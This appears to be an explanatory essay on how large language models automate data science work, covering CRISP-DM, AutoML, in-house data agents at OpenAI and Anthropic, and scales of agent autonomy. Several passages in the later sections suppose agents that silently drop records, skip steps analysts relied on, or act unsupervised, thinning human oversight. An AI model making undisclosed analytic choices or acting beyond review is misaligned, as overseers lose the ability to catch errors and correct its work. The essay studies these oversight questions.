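# Automating data science with large language models: replacing analysts, assisting them, and what each means for oversight

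## What does a data scientist do, and which parts can AI do?

Data scientists handle and analyse data to reach conclusions that support decisions. Their work runs from framing a question to reporting an answer, and it draws on statistics, machine learning and database engineering. For decades, people specified the steps of an analysis and software carried them out. Large language models can now write those steps as well as explain them. A large language model is a program that has learned, from a very large body of text, to continue whatever text it receives, and computer code is also text. Whether it replaces analysts or assists them depends partly on what their job contains, and fitting statistical models is a smaller part of that job than outsiders tend to think.

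### One project, from the question to the report

The best-known description of the job is CRISP-DM, the Cross-Industry Standard Process for Data Mining ("data mining" is the older name for finding useful patterns in data). *CRISP-DM 1.0* (Chapman, Clinton and colleagues, 2000) divides a project into six phases. One of its examples is a business, apparently a bank, that wants to keep its customers by predicting when they are likely to move to a competitor. The business also asks whether customers who use branches, cash machines or the internet differ in how often they leave, and whether lower cash-machine fees would keep the most valuable customers.

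In the first phase, business understanding, the analyst finds out what the bank wants and turns it into a question that data can answer. "Keep our customers" might become "estimate each customer's chance of closing the account within six months". Under that definition, a customer who moves their salary to a rival bank but leaves ten euros in the old account counts as loyal, though managers would consider that customer lost. Chapman and colleagues warn that an analyst who neglects this phase may spend great effort on "the right answers to the wrong questions".

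Data understanding comes next. The analyst collects the records, looks at how the values are distributed, and checks for gaps and errors. An age of 999, for example, probably means that nobody knew the age. Data preparation then produces the table that the model will use. The analyst picks the rows and columns, repairs or drops faulty records, merges the branch records with the internet records, and builds new columns such as the change in a customer's monthly payments. In the modelling step that follows, the analyst fits a statistical model to past customers whose outcomes the bank knows, and tests it on others who were held back.

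Evaluation, in this scheme, means checking whether the model serves the bank's purpose, which even an accurate model may fail to do. Suppose the strongest sign that a customer will leave is a phone call asking how to close an account. The model predicts well, but the bank finds out too late to act. Deployment, the last phase, may be a written report or a system that scores every customer each month.

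Chapman and colleagues write that moving back and forth between the phases is always necessary. *Adapting the CRISP-DM Data Mining Process* (Plotnikova, Dumas and Milani, 2021), a case study in financial services, notes that organisations often extend and adapt such standard processes.

The bank also wants to know *why* customers leave, and a predictive model is of limited help with that. Suppose that people who pay many cash-machine fees leave more often. The fees may be the reason they leave. Or they may have moved to a town where the bank has no machines, so they pay fees to use other banks' machines, and they would leave whatever the fee was. A table of fees and departures can look the same in both cases. *CRISP-DM Twenty Years Later* (Martínez-Plumed, Contreras-Ochando and colleagues, 2019) observes that such "what if" questions require an expert's knowledge of what causes what, which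 makes the phases between the business question and the result harder to automate.

### Work outside the six phases

Martínez-Plumed and colleagues think CRISP-DM still suits a project that starts with a clear goal and a stock of data. They call its six phases goal-oriented, and compare such a project to mining a deposit that somebody has already found. Much of modern data science is closer to prospecting, in their view, and so they add a group of six exploratory activities:

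- goal exploration, or looking for business goals that data could serve;
- data source exploration, or finding new and valuable sources of data;
- data value exploration, or working out what the data might be worth and for what;
- result exploration, or relating findings back to the business goals;
- narrative exploration, or drawing a story out of the data, in words or pictures;
- product exploration, or turning what the data offers into a service or an app.

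One of the paper's examples is BBVA, a large Spanish bank that had years of card payment records and suspected that shops and restaurants would pay to know what tourists bought, where and when. In the paper's reconstruction, no one fitted a predictive model. Instead, the bank looked through its data, settled on an interactive website as the goal, prepared the data, studied the resulting maps to decide which companies to approach, and wrote short stories about French and German visitors to draw an audience.

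The remaining group, data management, covers the supply and upkeep of data. Data acquisition means obtaining or creating data. The bank with the fee question, for example, could lower fees for a random sample of customers and record who leaves. Data simulation produces artificial data from a model of some system, for instance to try out a policy. Data architecting means designing how the data fits together and where it is stored, and data release means making it available to others.

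That makes sixteen activities. No project needs all of them or has to do them in a fixed order. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues call a project's path through the activities a trajectory. To test the list, they checked it against 51 real projects that a working group of the US standards institute NIST had collected, and found no missing activities. Nearly half of the projects consisted mainly of data management. The collection was about very large datasets, so that share is weak evidence about data science in general, but it does show that a real data project can consist mostly of work other than model fitting.

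### What researchers expected machines to do first

In *Automating Data Science* (2021), De Bie, De Raedt and colleagues asked which parts of the work could be automated, before language models could do much of it. They sort tasks by how open-ended they are and how much they depend on context. An open-ended task lacks a precise goal and a measure of success. Context includes knowledge of the field, the people affected, safety and ethics. Combining the two dimensions gives four kinds of work, shown here with examples from the bank.

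| Kind of work | Open-ended? | Dependent on context? | In the bank project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data exploration | More | More | Deciding which questions about departures are worth asking |
| Data engineering | More | Less | Matching branch records to internet records |
| Model building | Less | Less | Fitting the model that estimates each customer's risk |
| Exploitation | Less | More | Turning risk estimates into offers, and watching the results |

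On this view model building should go first, and by 2021 it largely had. The modelling task has a compact mathematical form. Let X be the set of possible customer records and Y the two outcomes, "leaves" and "stays". A learning program searches a family F of functions from X to Y for the function with the smallest loss L (the penalty for wrong predictions) on a set E of past examples:

f* = arg min L(f, E), over all f in F

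The analyst still has to choose the family, the learning method and the hyperparameters, which are settings that the fitting does not determine. If F is a family of decision trees, which sort customers by yes-or-no questions, the maximum number of questions per customer is a hyperparameter. Even experts often find good choices only by trial and error. In automated machine learning, or AutoML, a program does this trial and error, testing combinations of methods and settings and keeping the one that predicts best.

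Auto-WEKA was one of the first such systems. A later system, Auto-sklearn, clearly beat human experts in the human track of the 2015/2016 ChaLearn AutoML Challenge, although results from the same contest suggest that experts could improve the best automatic models considerably by hand. Amazon and Google were selling AutoML systems by early 2018. AutoML needs a finished table, known outcomes and a number to optimise, and it cannot detect that the bank has defined "leaves" badly.

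Automating data engineering could save more effort. De Bie and colleagues cite an estimate that it often takes 80% of the human effort in a project. It was hard to automate because each dataset has its own problems. They describe a study of how warming affects tundra plants, in which the researchers had to join temperature records to plant measurements by place and date, reconcile plant names that were spelled differently or mistyped, and decide which extreme values to discard. Software could help with each step, but someone first had to know that the temperature records were worth joining.

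The authors predicted useful advances in the coming years in every area except data exploration, where they thought progress would take more effort. They saw great potential across the whole field for assistance, one of the three forms of automation they distinguish, and expected tools to complement experts more than replace them. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues had likewise judged in 2019 that exploratory activities, which call for curiosity and business sense, would be harder to automate.

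### Assistants, agents and benchmarks

Language models changed the basis for this forecast because they accept tasks in ordinary words. With AutoML, someone must first reduce the problem to a table and a number, whereas a language model will try to answer "why are we losing customers in the north?" as it stands. *Measuring Data Science Automation* (Testini, Hernández-Orallo and Pacchiardi, 2025) adds that nearly all data science is done through text, whether code or prose, and that the models have plenty of relevant material online to learn from.

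People use these models mainly as assistants or as agents. An assistant does the steps a person asks for, and the person decides their sequence. The bank's analyst might ask for a database query that counts the accounts closed last year, run it, look at the number and decide what to ask next. An agent chooses the sequence of steps itself and acts through tools, which are programs it can operate. *Data Agents* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists database engines, plotting software and code interpreters among the usual tools.

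In tool use, the model writes a query as text, and the surrounding software runs it and adds the result to the text the model reads next. The model then writes another step, and the cycle repeats until it produces an answer. An agent asked why closures rose in March could find the right table, count closures by region, identify the one region that accounts for the rise, draw a chart and write a paragraph about it, without further input from the analyst.

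Luo and colleagues point out that an early error in data work can spread. If the agent merges two tables wrongly at the start, every later figure will carry the mistake. How easily a person can catch it depends partly on the record the agent keeps of its work. *Demonstration of BobFlow* (Bai, Huang and Li, 2026) reports that in a plain chat the analyst sees little of the intermediate steps. Other systems have the agent write its work into scripts, or into notebooks that show code and its results side by side, so the analyst can read and change each step.

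Researchers compare assistants and agents using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. According to Testini and colleagues, most benchmarks pair each task with a reference answer. This works better for questions like "How many accounts closed last year?" than for questions like "What should the bank look into?"

### What agents do in late 2026

*Inside OpenAI's in-house data agent* (Xu, Suresh and Tang, 2026) is the fullest first-hand account of an agent in daily use. The agent works across about 70,000 datasets, so many that finding the right table can take longer than most other parts of an analysis. When an employee types a question, the agent searches descriptions of the tables, past queries and the code that produces the data, then writes and runs its own queries. If a result looks wrong, for instance because a faulty merge has left no rows, it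 looks for the cause and tries again. It can ask for clarification when a question is unclear, and if nobody replies it uses a default. For example, it might use the last seven or thirty days for a question about business growth that gives no dates. It also publishes notebooks and reports, and employees have it repeat routine jobs such as weekly business reports.

An empty table is easy to notice, but Xu and colleagues also name faults that can spoil a result without anyone noticing, such as merges that match many rows to many rows. In the bank's case, a customer with two accounts and three addresses could be counted as six customers. The agent therefore lists its assumptions and steps beside each answer and links to the underlying results.

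In September 2026 OpenAI began selling a general version of its data agent. *Now everyone can put data to work* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an agent that connects to a company's databases, investigates what has changed, builds dashboards and carries out follow-up actions that the user approves. Nearly all of OpenAI's own product team uses such agents to analyse company data. Kerner (2026), in *OpenAI's new data agent skips a benchmark*, quotes an OpenAI manager, Arpan Shah, as saying that a year earlier only a very small fraction of data questions there were handled from start to finish without human help, and that now every employee can "self-serve". Shah was launching the product, and Kerner notes that OpenAI has published no accuracy figure for it. OpenAI still has a human data team, which it credits with writing the shared business definitions, setting the access rules and putting safeguards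 around sensitive data.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports much the same division of labour. Claude handles 95% of its business analytics queries, and the company's data scientists use the time they save for causal modelling, forecasting and machine learning. Staff can put questions to Claude in Slack, the workplace chat program, and *Self-service data analytics in Slack* (Peng and Zhao, 2026) attributes the quality of the answers to agreed definitions, written analytical conventions and regular testing. This division of labour reverses the 2021 forecast that modelling would be automated first. The forecast was partly right, since AutoML automated the search for a good model, but people still had to decide what to model and why.

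Both companies are describing their own products. Robin Linacre, a data scientist who maintains Splink, a program for matching records that refer to the same person, has no such product to sell but gives a similar account. In *Data Science in the Age of AI*, Linacre (2026) reports having barely written a line of code in the past year, and says the job is now to guide agents and find good ways for them to check their own work. In one project, Linacre wanted a better rule for deciding whether two differently spelt names sound alike. The agent gathered pairs of words from sources such as a pronouncing dictionary and lists of foreign place names, then searched for simple rules for telling the pairs apart. This took about 20 prompts, and Linacre estimates it would have taken a person two weeks or more.

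Linacre advises that "the stronger the feedback loop, the larger the task we can safely delegate". The sound-alike project had a strong feedback loop because the agent could score every candidate rule against word pairs for which it already had the answer. The bank's prediction of which customers will leave also has a strong loop, though a slower one, because the bank will know in six months who closed an account. The bank's question about fees has no feedback loop until the bank lowers fees for some customers and not for others.

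## When does AI replace an analyst, and when does it assist one?

When the bank's analyst has a language model write the query that counts last year's closed accounts, the model replaces the analyst at that one step, which the analyst used to do. The model also assists the analyst, who still runs the project. Much of the disagreement about whether AI replaces analysts arises because some people are considering a single step and others the whole project.

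### Who does the step, who chooses it, and whether the task changes

It helps to ask separately who carries out a step, who decides which step comes next, and whether the task stays the same once AI does it. In substitution, the AI does a task that a person used to do, and the task stays the same. In assistance, a person keeps control of the work, and the AI does or improves defined parts of it. Both can happen at once, as in the account query.

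Testini and colleagues separate how much control the AI has from how much the task changes, and call the two "related yet orthogonal". Whether the AI decides a lot or a little for itself, its task may be the same one people had before or a very different one, so the bank could have any of four arrangements.

| | The task stays the same | The task changes |
|---|---|---|
| A person decides the steps | The analyst asks for the usual monthly query, then for the usual chart | The analyst has the model sort 50,000 complaint letters that nobody had time to read, and directs each round of sorting |
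| The AI decides the steps | An agent prepares the usual monthly report in the usual format | An agent watches all accounts and writes only when departures look unusual, and the monthly report disappears |

In practice, a change in the task can still affect who controls it. Testini and colleagues point out that a language model may not need good charts to explore data, because it may be able to interpret large tables directly. Analysts draw charts because people see patterns sooner in a picture than in a column of numbers. An agent that skips the charts might be just as accurate. But an analyst who used those charts to follow the work could no longer do so, and the bank would have reduced the analyst's control without anyone deciding to.

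### How far a task can change

Testini and colleagues use the SAMR model, which Ruben Puentedura devised for schoolteachers in 2006, to describe how much a task changes. SAMR stands for substitution, augmentation, modification and redefinition. *The Substitution Augmentation Modification Redefinition (SAMR) Model* (Hamilton, Rosenberg and Akcaoglu, 2016) illustrates each level with a classroom example, and each has a counterpart in the bank.

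- **Substitution** brings no functional change. A maths teacher replaces printed review questions with digital ones. At the bank, an agent writes the analyst's monthly query, and the manager receives the same table as before.
- **Augmentation**, in SAMR's sense, is substitution with some functional improvement. Children read and listen to stories on their own devices, where the teacher used to read one story to the whole class. The bank's agent produces the usual table and also flags branches whose records arrived incomplete.
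- **Modification** means a significant redesign. A science teacher replaces a diagram of light with a simulation that students can alter. The bank drops the fixed table, and managers put their own questions to the agent.
- **Redefinition** creates new tasks. Pupils argue a case in a video they have edited, where they would once have written an essay. The bank stops commissioning studies of departures and has an agent try small fee changes on random samples of customers every week. Its analysts now have to decide which experiments on customers are acceptable, which was never part of their job.

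The standard example of redesign is the lamplighter. Frey and Osborne, in *Generative AI and the Future of Work*, observe that electric street lighting automated this job by making the climbing unnecessary, and that nobody built robots to carry ladders and climb lampposts. They warn that forecasters who only count how many of a job's tasks a machine can do will conclude that lamplighters, lift operators and switchboard operators are safe, although machines have replaced all three. Testini and colleagues apply the same lesson to testing. A robot that climbed lampposts would have scored highly at lighting gas lamps, but it would have been useless once streets had electric lights.

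Some steps in data work are needed only because of how the data is collected. For example, matching a bank's branch records to its internet records is slow because the same customer appears under different spellings. An AI could learn to do the matching, or the bank could give every customer a single number when they open an account, so that new records would need no matching. An AI that is poor at a step may therefore still displace the person who does it, if someone finds a way to eliminate the step.

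The comparison is imperfect because anyone can see whether a lamp is lit, however it was done, while a manager cannot tell from a report on departures whether the merge behind it was sound. Redesigning an analysis may remove a step that produced nothing useful itself but gave someone a chance to notice an error.

Some evidence suggests that, in businesses generally, redesigning work matters more than simply substituting AI for workers. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on interviews with people at 58 companies that use Claude. Interviewees said the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles and workplaces around AI, and they described few layoffs but reduced hiring. These accounts come from one vendor's customers and cover many kinds of work.

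### What the critics of SAMR say

SAMR is a weak basis for any of this. Hamilton and colleagues found no theoretical explanation of it in the peer-reviewed literature. Puentedura had published it largely as presentation slides, with little evidence that the four levels differ, and teachers interpreted it in incompatible ways. One teacher drew the levels as coffee drinks, from black coffee to pumpkin spice, which makes redefinition look like a mere addition to the original task.

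Hamilton and colleagues object mainly to the ranking. SAMR encourages teachers to "move up", on the theory that higher levels produce better learning. Puentedura supported this with four studies from a review of 20 articles. Their effect sizes (the gap between groups, measured in standard deviations) rose with each level, from 0.029 at substitution to 1.563 at redefinition. Hamilton and colleagues reply that differences in the pupils, measures and settings could explain the pattern. They add that in the study with the largest effect, the benefit came from the guidance pupils received, which a teacher or a printed sheet might have given equally well. They also object that SAMR leaves out context and emphasizes the product of a lesson more than the process of learning.

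These objections carry over to data science. A bank that must send its regulator the same table every quarter wants substitution, and redesigning the task would get in the way. Focusing on the product is also a problem, because two agents can deliver identical reports even if only one has left a record that an analyst can follow. Testini and colleagues do rank the levels in one respect, since they expect modification and redefinition to allow more automation. But more automation is no reason to think the resulting analysis is better, so SAMR is safest as a vocabulary for how much a task has changed.

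### Mechanisation, composition and assistance

De Bie and colleagues offer a scheme from data science that sorts automation by what the software contributes. "Mechanisation" covers tasks so well specified that no person needs to be involved, such as putting the values in a table on a common scale. They also place AutoML in this category. "Composition" means ordering tasks sensibly or joining their parts together. Tools for this already existed in 2021, including programs in which an analyst lays out a workflow and reuses it.

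In their scheme, "assistance" means producing things that help a person work, such as charts, patterns and explanations. In FlashExtract, one of their examples, the analyst highlights a few values in a messy file and the program works out a rule for extracting the rest. They also imagined an assistant that watches the analyst throughout a project and points out inappropriate choices, reversing the usual arrangement in which a person checks the machine.

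Testini and colleagues class mechanisation and composition as automation and treat assistance separately. That distinction is harder to apply to language-model agents, which can do all three while answering one question. OpenAI's data agent, for example, runs fixed calculations (mechanisation), arranges its own sequence of queries (composition), and lists its assumptions for the employee who asked (assistance). The biggest change since 2021 is in composition, as agents now arrange steps that analysts used to arrange.

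De Bie and colleagues wrote that they wanted automation to change data scientists' work and make it easier, not to replace the people doing it. An employer who buys the software may have other aims.

### The same 12 hours, counted two ways

Whether AI has replaced someone also depends on the unit of work being considered. Suppose the bank's project takes an analyst 40 hours, divided as in the table below. The hours are invented, but the arithmetic works the same way with other numbers.

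| Step | Hours | If AI only cleans the data | If AI does all but framing and sign-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framing the question | 6 | Analyst | Analyst |
| Finding and exploring the data | 5 | Analyst | AI |
| Cleaning and merging | 12 | AI | AI |
| Modelling | 5 | Analyst | AI |
| Checking the model against the bank's purpose | 3 | Analyst | AI |
| Writing the report | 5 | Analyst | AI |
| Sign-off | 4 | Analyst | Analyst |
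| **Hours the AI takes over** | | **12 of 40** | **30 of 40** |

When AI does all of the data cleaning and nothing else, it replaces the analyst at that task. If cleaning took up 30% of the project's hours, the analyst would probably say that the AI helps. Someone whose entire job was cleaning data for other analysts would say that the same software replaced them.

When AI takes over 30 of the 40 hours in a project, the analyst keeps ten and can do four projects a week instead of one. If the bank only ever needed four projects a week, it used to employ four analysts and now needs one. AI has replaced people at five of the seven steps in each project. It assists the analyst who stays, but the team has lost three posts.

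There is no single correct unit for measuring what AI replaces. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) explains that a job usually combines several tasks, and an occupation combines jobs with different mixes of tasks. Evidence that AI can do a task does not show that a firm will adopt it, or that anyone will lose a job. The choice of unit can also change a forecast considerably. Frey and Osborne estimated in 2013 that 47% of jobs were exposed to advances in machine learning and robotics, but they rated whole occupations. Later work by Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn, cited in *The Agentic Economy* (2026), shows that estimates built up from tasks often imply a lower risk.

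### When the analyst becomes a reviewer

Somewhere between AI taking over 12 hours of the work and taking over 30, the analyst's job changes from doing an analysis to judging one, but the number of hours alone doesn't determine where. When AI only cleans the data, the analyst still spends 18 hours exploring, modelling, checking and writing, and works with the cleaned table for nearly all of that time. An analyst who plots customers' ages and finds nobody over 70 will go back and check why. When AI does everything between the question and the report, the analyst sees only those two. A reasonable place to draw the line is the point where the analyst's only contact with the steps in between is through the finished result.

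Sign-off also becomes harder at that point. Four hours was enough for an analyst who had done the other 36 hours of work and knew its weak spots. Someone seeing the report for the first time may need 12. The bank would then save 22 hours instead of the 30 it expected. If it still allows only four hours for sign-off, the analyst has to accept much of the report without checking it.

The framing of the question can also suffer when an agent explores the data. In the previous section, one definition of a departure missed customers who moved their salaries elsewhere and left ten euros in their accounts. Analysts tend to find such customers while exploring the data, and then revise the question. If an agent does the exploring and doesn't mention these customers, the analyst has no reason to revise it.

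Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, give an economic reason why firms might drift towards this arrangement. Their example is a data scientist whose work has five steps: defining the business question, fetching data, building the analysis, drafting the report and presenting it. A person does the first and last steps by hand. AI does the middle three as a "chain", and a person checks only the draft report. Demirer and colleagues call the report "augmented" because a person checks what the AI produced, and they call fetching and analysing the data "automated" because nobody checks the results before the AI uses them.

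Checking only the end of a chain saves time. If a chain runs from step *l* to step *r*, the expected human time is

t_r / (q_l × … × q_r)

where t_r is the time it takes to instruct the AI and check the last step once, and each q is the probability that the AI gets a step right. The person repeats the process until the chain succeeds. Suppose that each check takes an hour and the AI gets each of three steps right nine times in ten. Checking every step takes 3 × 1/0.9, or about 3.3 hours. Checking only the last takes 1/0.729, or about 1.4 hours, even though the whole chain fails more than a quarter of the time.

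In the model, the saving depends on the assumption that checking the last step is enough to discover a failure anywhere in the chain. This assumption often fails in data analysis, where a report can read well even though a bad merge has counted one customer six times. Demirer and colleagues acknowledge that checking might cost more as a chain grows longer, but leave this out to keep the notation simple. For a bank, this extra checking could account for most of the cost.

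### Four meanings of "augmentation"

Demirer and colleagues use "augmented" for a step that AI performs and a person verifies. SAMR uses "augmentation" for a machine that takes over a person's task and does it somewhat better. Many economists use the word for something closer to the opposite of replacement. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026) reports that Brynjolfsson and Mitchell apply it to technologies that complement workers, and that these tend to raise both productivity and employment. An agent that writes the monthly query faster than the analyst did would count as augmentation under SAMR even if the bank then dismissed the analyst.

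Anthropic, which publishes the most widely used figures on the subject, draws the distinction in a fourth way. It defines augmentation as collaborative interaction in which the AI complements the user's abilities, and automation as interaction in which the user delegates to the AI. These categories describe the form of the interaction, so the same task can fall into either. Summarising last month's sales might be augmentation when a manager types the request and discusses the answer, but automation when a program sends it. According to the *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025), automation was the more common pattern for 47% of tasks in the Claude chat application and 97% of tasks when businesses called Claude from their own software.

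Small differences in classification can reverse the result. *The AI Skills Shift* (2026) analyses 3,364 interaction patterns from Anthropic's data and classifies 78.7% of them as augmentation, which it presents as a challenge to the idea of AI as a "job killer". The largest group, at 32.5%, is "feedback loops", in which a person responds to the AI's attempts until the result is acceptable, as when an analyst keeps pasting error messages back until a query runs. Anthropic's own scheme, which Demirer and colleagues follow, classifies these loops as automation. Reclassifying them this way cuts augmentation to 46.2% and changes the conclusion from "mostly helping" to "mostly delegating".

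In January 2026, Anthropic began measuring AI autonomy separately from task complexity and success rate. This is an improvement because an AI may make most of the decisions in a long conversation and none when it carries out a single instruction.

### Control on paper and control in fact

Assistance requires a person to keep control, and Shneiderman (2020) argues in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* that a good design can have high levels of both human control and automation. Shneiderman puts the two on separate axes. Older scales used a single line, from a person deciding everything to a computer deciding everything, so more automation meant less human control. A camera, for example, sets its own focus and exposure, while the photographer still decides what to photograph and when.

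Suppose an agent carries out the whole study of departures, records every merge, and lets the analyst change the definition of "leaves" and rerun everything in ten minutes. Trying a second definition used to take a week, so few analysts did it. This analyst does less of the work but has more control over the result. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) adds that both too much automation with too little control and too much control with too little automation are failures. An analyst who insists on approving 3,000 corrected postcodes one by one will make mistakes and have no time left for the definition of "leaves".

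Formal authority is a poor guide to which of these situations a person is in. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) gives the example of trading algorithms that could destabilise a market before any human can react, which makes the traders' authority meaningless. An analyst usually has time to react to a report, but runs short of time to read it.

*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, interactive agents at the company were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. Many turned to "meta-work", the study's term for monitoring agents and building tools that make their activity visible. Anthropic uses AI more heavily than almost any other employer, so these figures show what may happen elsewhere but are weak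 evidence about a typical bank today.

Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, relates the study to an old idea from cognitive systems engineering, a branch of safety science that dates from the early 1980s. The field holds that new automation changes people's work and creates new kinds of work, rather than simply reducing it. Supervising agents is such work, and people are under pressure to do it quickly. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, reports that 80% of the delays in Claude sessions at Anthropic came from agents waiting for a person. The easiest way to cut those delays is to approve requests faster or let agents ask less often. Hochstein notes that the study does not discuss whether keeping the agents busy matters to the business.

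A person who approves an analysis without being able to find its main choices, understand them and insist on different ones has delegated the work, even if the organisation chart says otherwise. Meeting this standard doesn't require reading everything, just as the head of a data team has never read every line of the staff's code. Whether the bank's analyst with 30 hours of AI work to sign off has delegated it depends on the record the agent keeps and on whether the analyst is allowed four hours or 12 to review it.

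### Is it only a matter of degree?

One could conclude that there is no real line between replacing an analyst and assisting one, and that the argument is about what to call the middle of a scale. Analysts have been handing steps to machines for decades. Statistical software took over days of arithmetic, AutoML took over much of the choice of model, and agents now take over more. It is hard to name the one additional step that turns help into replacement, and Testini and colleagues describe autonomy as a spectrum. The unit of counting is a choice, and so is the category for feedback loops. The most independent agent still works on a question that some person cared about, and hands-on analysts already rely on software they have never inspected.

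Most of that is right, and it rules out any definition based on a number of hours, but the comparison with older software is weak. Analysts can trust a regression program they have never inspected because its task is fully specified, so the same data and settings give the same answer, and because thousands of other people have used it. De Bie and colleagues would call this mechanisation. Cleaning the bank's records requires choices that depend on those particular records. An agent that cleans them makes those choices afresh, so someone has to be able to find out what it chose.

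As AI takes over more of an analyst's hours, the analyst's ability to correct errors declines unevenly, and handing over the last few hours of contact with the data can remove most of the remaining chance of catching a mistake. Suppose an AI agent drops every customer whose age is missing, and most of these customers opened their accounts at a branch decades ago. An analyst who cleans the data will see their records. One who receives the cleaned table may still notice that old accounts are scarce. One who receives only the report may see no figure that looks wrong.

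Replacing an analyst with an agent also changes who is responsible. Managers have always signed for work they did not do, but they could ask the analyst who did it, and that analyst was answerable for the choices. An agent can describe its choices when asked, but it has no job to lose and cannot take the blame. The person who signs is then responsible for every choice, including those they have never heard of. Whether that is fair depends less on the agent's capability than on how the bank has arranged the work. With the same agent and the same 30 hours, an analyst is still in charge of the analysis if they can open the merge and have an afternoon to do it.

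## What lies between answering questions and working alone?

Most uses of AI in data work fall between writing a single query at an analyst's request and producing a finished report for an analyst to sign. Autonomy is how far the AI decides what to do next without a person's approval. Engineers began numbering degrees of autonomy long before language models existed. Several scales are now in use, and they don't all measure the same thing. "Level 3" can mean a computer that shortens a list of options on one scale and an agent that plans and runs a whole analysis on another.

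### Ten levels for undersea robots

In the 1970s, commercial divers were reaching the limits of how deep they could safely work, and the remote-controlled vehicles that might replace them were clumsy. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed how a human operator and a computer could share control of such a vehicle. A system from the same MIT laboratory let an operator program a mechanical arm to unscrew a nut. The arm turned the nut, pulled, and turned again if it met resistance. The operator could take over at any moment by moving the control stick.

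Sheridan and Verplank listed ten ways to divide a decision between a person and a computer. The list below uses the wording that later became standard and applies it to a decision from the bank project about which customers count as having left. The obvious rule, that a customer has left if they close their account within six months, misses those who moved their salary elsewhere without closing the account.

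1. The computer gives no help, and the analyst writes the rule.
2. The computer lists all the possible rules.
3. It narrows the list to a few.
4. It recommends one rule.
5. It applies the recommended rule if the analyst approves.
6. It gives the analyst a limited time to object, then applies the rule.
7. It applies the rule and always tells the analyst afterwards.
8. It applies the rule and tells the analyst only if asked.
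9. It applies the rule and tells the analyst only if it decides to.
10. It decides everything and ignores the analyst.

The steps between levels are uneven. An analyst's absence holds up the work at level 5 but not at level 6. From level 7 to level 9, the computer does the same thing to the data, and only what the analyst knows about it changes. The scale therefore combines how much the computer decides with how much the person finds out. Sheridan remarked in 2000 that people had taken the level descriptions more seriously than expected.

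In the same year, *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) split the work into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and doing it. It graded the automation of each function separately. Two invented agents at the bank, graded from 1 to 10 on each function, show why separate grades help.

| Function | Agent that prepares the study | Agent that sends the offers |
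|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | 8 | 1 |
| Analysing it | 7 | 4 |
| Deciding | 4 | 7 |
| Acting | 1 | 8 |
| **Average** | **5** | **5** |

The first agent collects and analyses the records largely by itself and recommends which customers should get a better deal, but doesn't contact them. The second works from a table the analyst put together, chooses who gets an offer, and writes to them. Both average 5, but only the first agent's mistakes go to a manager, who may question them before they reach customers.

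The four functions suit a control room better than a data project, because they all begin after somebody has decided what to look for. The rule for who has left is set at that earlier stage, so an agent could score 1 on every function and still be working from a rule that it proposed last month and nobody examined. Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to another researcher, also agree that existing models of this kind may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and they want research to move from artificial situations to real workplaces.

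### Six levels for data agents

Companies use the term "data agent" both for a chatbot that suggests a query and for a system that plans a whole study. In *A Survey of Data Agents*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) worry that buyers will trust such systems too much or too little, and that nobody will know whether the user or the vendor is liable when a system leaks data or misleads a manager. To address this, they propose a six-level scale based on who arranges the work, who deals directly with the data, and who is accountable.

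They describe a data task as two operations. Arranging the work, π, turns a task T, some data D and an environment E (the databases and tools) into a pipeline P, which is a sequence of steps. Executing it, ε, turns the pipeline into an output O:

π(T, D, E) → P, then ε(P, D, E) → O

At the bottom of the scale, a person does both π and ε. At higher levels, the agent first takes over parts of ε and later π as well. The first two columns below summarise the scale, and the others apply it to the bank's rule.

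| Level | What the agent does | Who settles the rule | Who could notice that it misses customers | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0: no autonomy | Nothing | The analyst | The analyst, while reading the records | The analyst |
| L1: assistance | Replies to prompts, with no access to the databases | The analyst, perhaps from the model's suggestions | The analyst | The analyst |
| L2: partial autonomy | Runs queries and tools within a sequence that a person designed | The analyst, though the agent may settle details such as joint accounts | The analyst, between steps | The analyst |
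| L3: conditional autonomy | Designs and runs the whole sequence while a person supervises | The agent, unless the analyst overrules it | The analyst, if the plan or report states the rule | On the scale, mainly the agent; in practice, the supervising analyst |
| L4: high autonomy | Finds problems and investigates them, with no request and no supervision | The agent | Nobody has the job, though a branch manager might notice by chance | On the scale, the agent; in practice, the bank |
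| L5: full autonomy | Invents new methods | The agent, perhaps using a measure of its own | Only someone who first works out what the new measure means | On the scale, the agent; in practice, the bank |

The last column is the scale's weakest part. Zhu and colleagues imagine fully autonomous agents that are also accountable, and they say that people hand over full responsibility at L4. But people are still responsible for the work at L4, even though they have stopped looking at it. A customer who receives an insulting letter from the bank's agent will complain to the bank.

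In their follow-up of February 2026, Luo and colleagues placed existing systems on the scale. L1 includes programs such as RetClean, which suggests missing values in a table. L2 includes programs such as CleanAgent, which works on the data directly and adjusts to the results. They called the most advanced research systems and commercial products "Proto-L3" because these plan multi-step work but rely on ready-made tools and human-written safeguards. They listed no examples for L4 and L5, which they described as visions.

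Those placements are already becoming outdated. OpenAI's data agent fits the description of L3 for everyday business questions, although people still write the definitions it relies on. Parts of L4 exist too. L4 combines starting work without a request and finishing it without supervision, but an agent can do one without the other. For example, an agent that watches the bank's accounts and writes to the analyst when departures look unusual starts work that nobody requested, even if the analyst then checks everything it reports.

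### Five roles for the person

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define five levels of autonomy by what the user does. They argue that autonomy is a design decision, so a developer can build an agent to run at any of the five levels with the same model and tools. They illustrate this with one request, given to the same agent at each level, to help the user understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022. At the lowest level, the user plans the research while the agent suggests search terms and completes lines of code. At the highest, the agent reads the literature, downloads datasets, analyses them and delivers a polished report.

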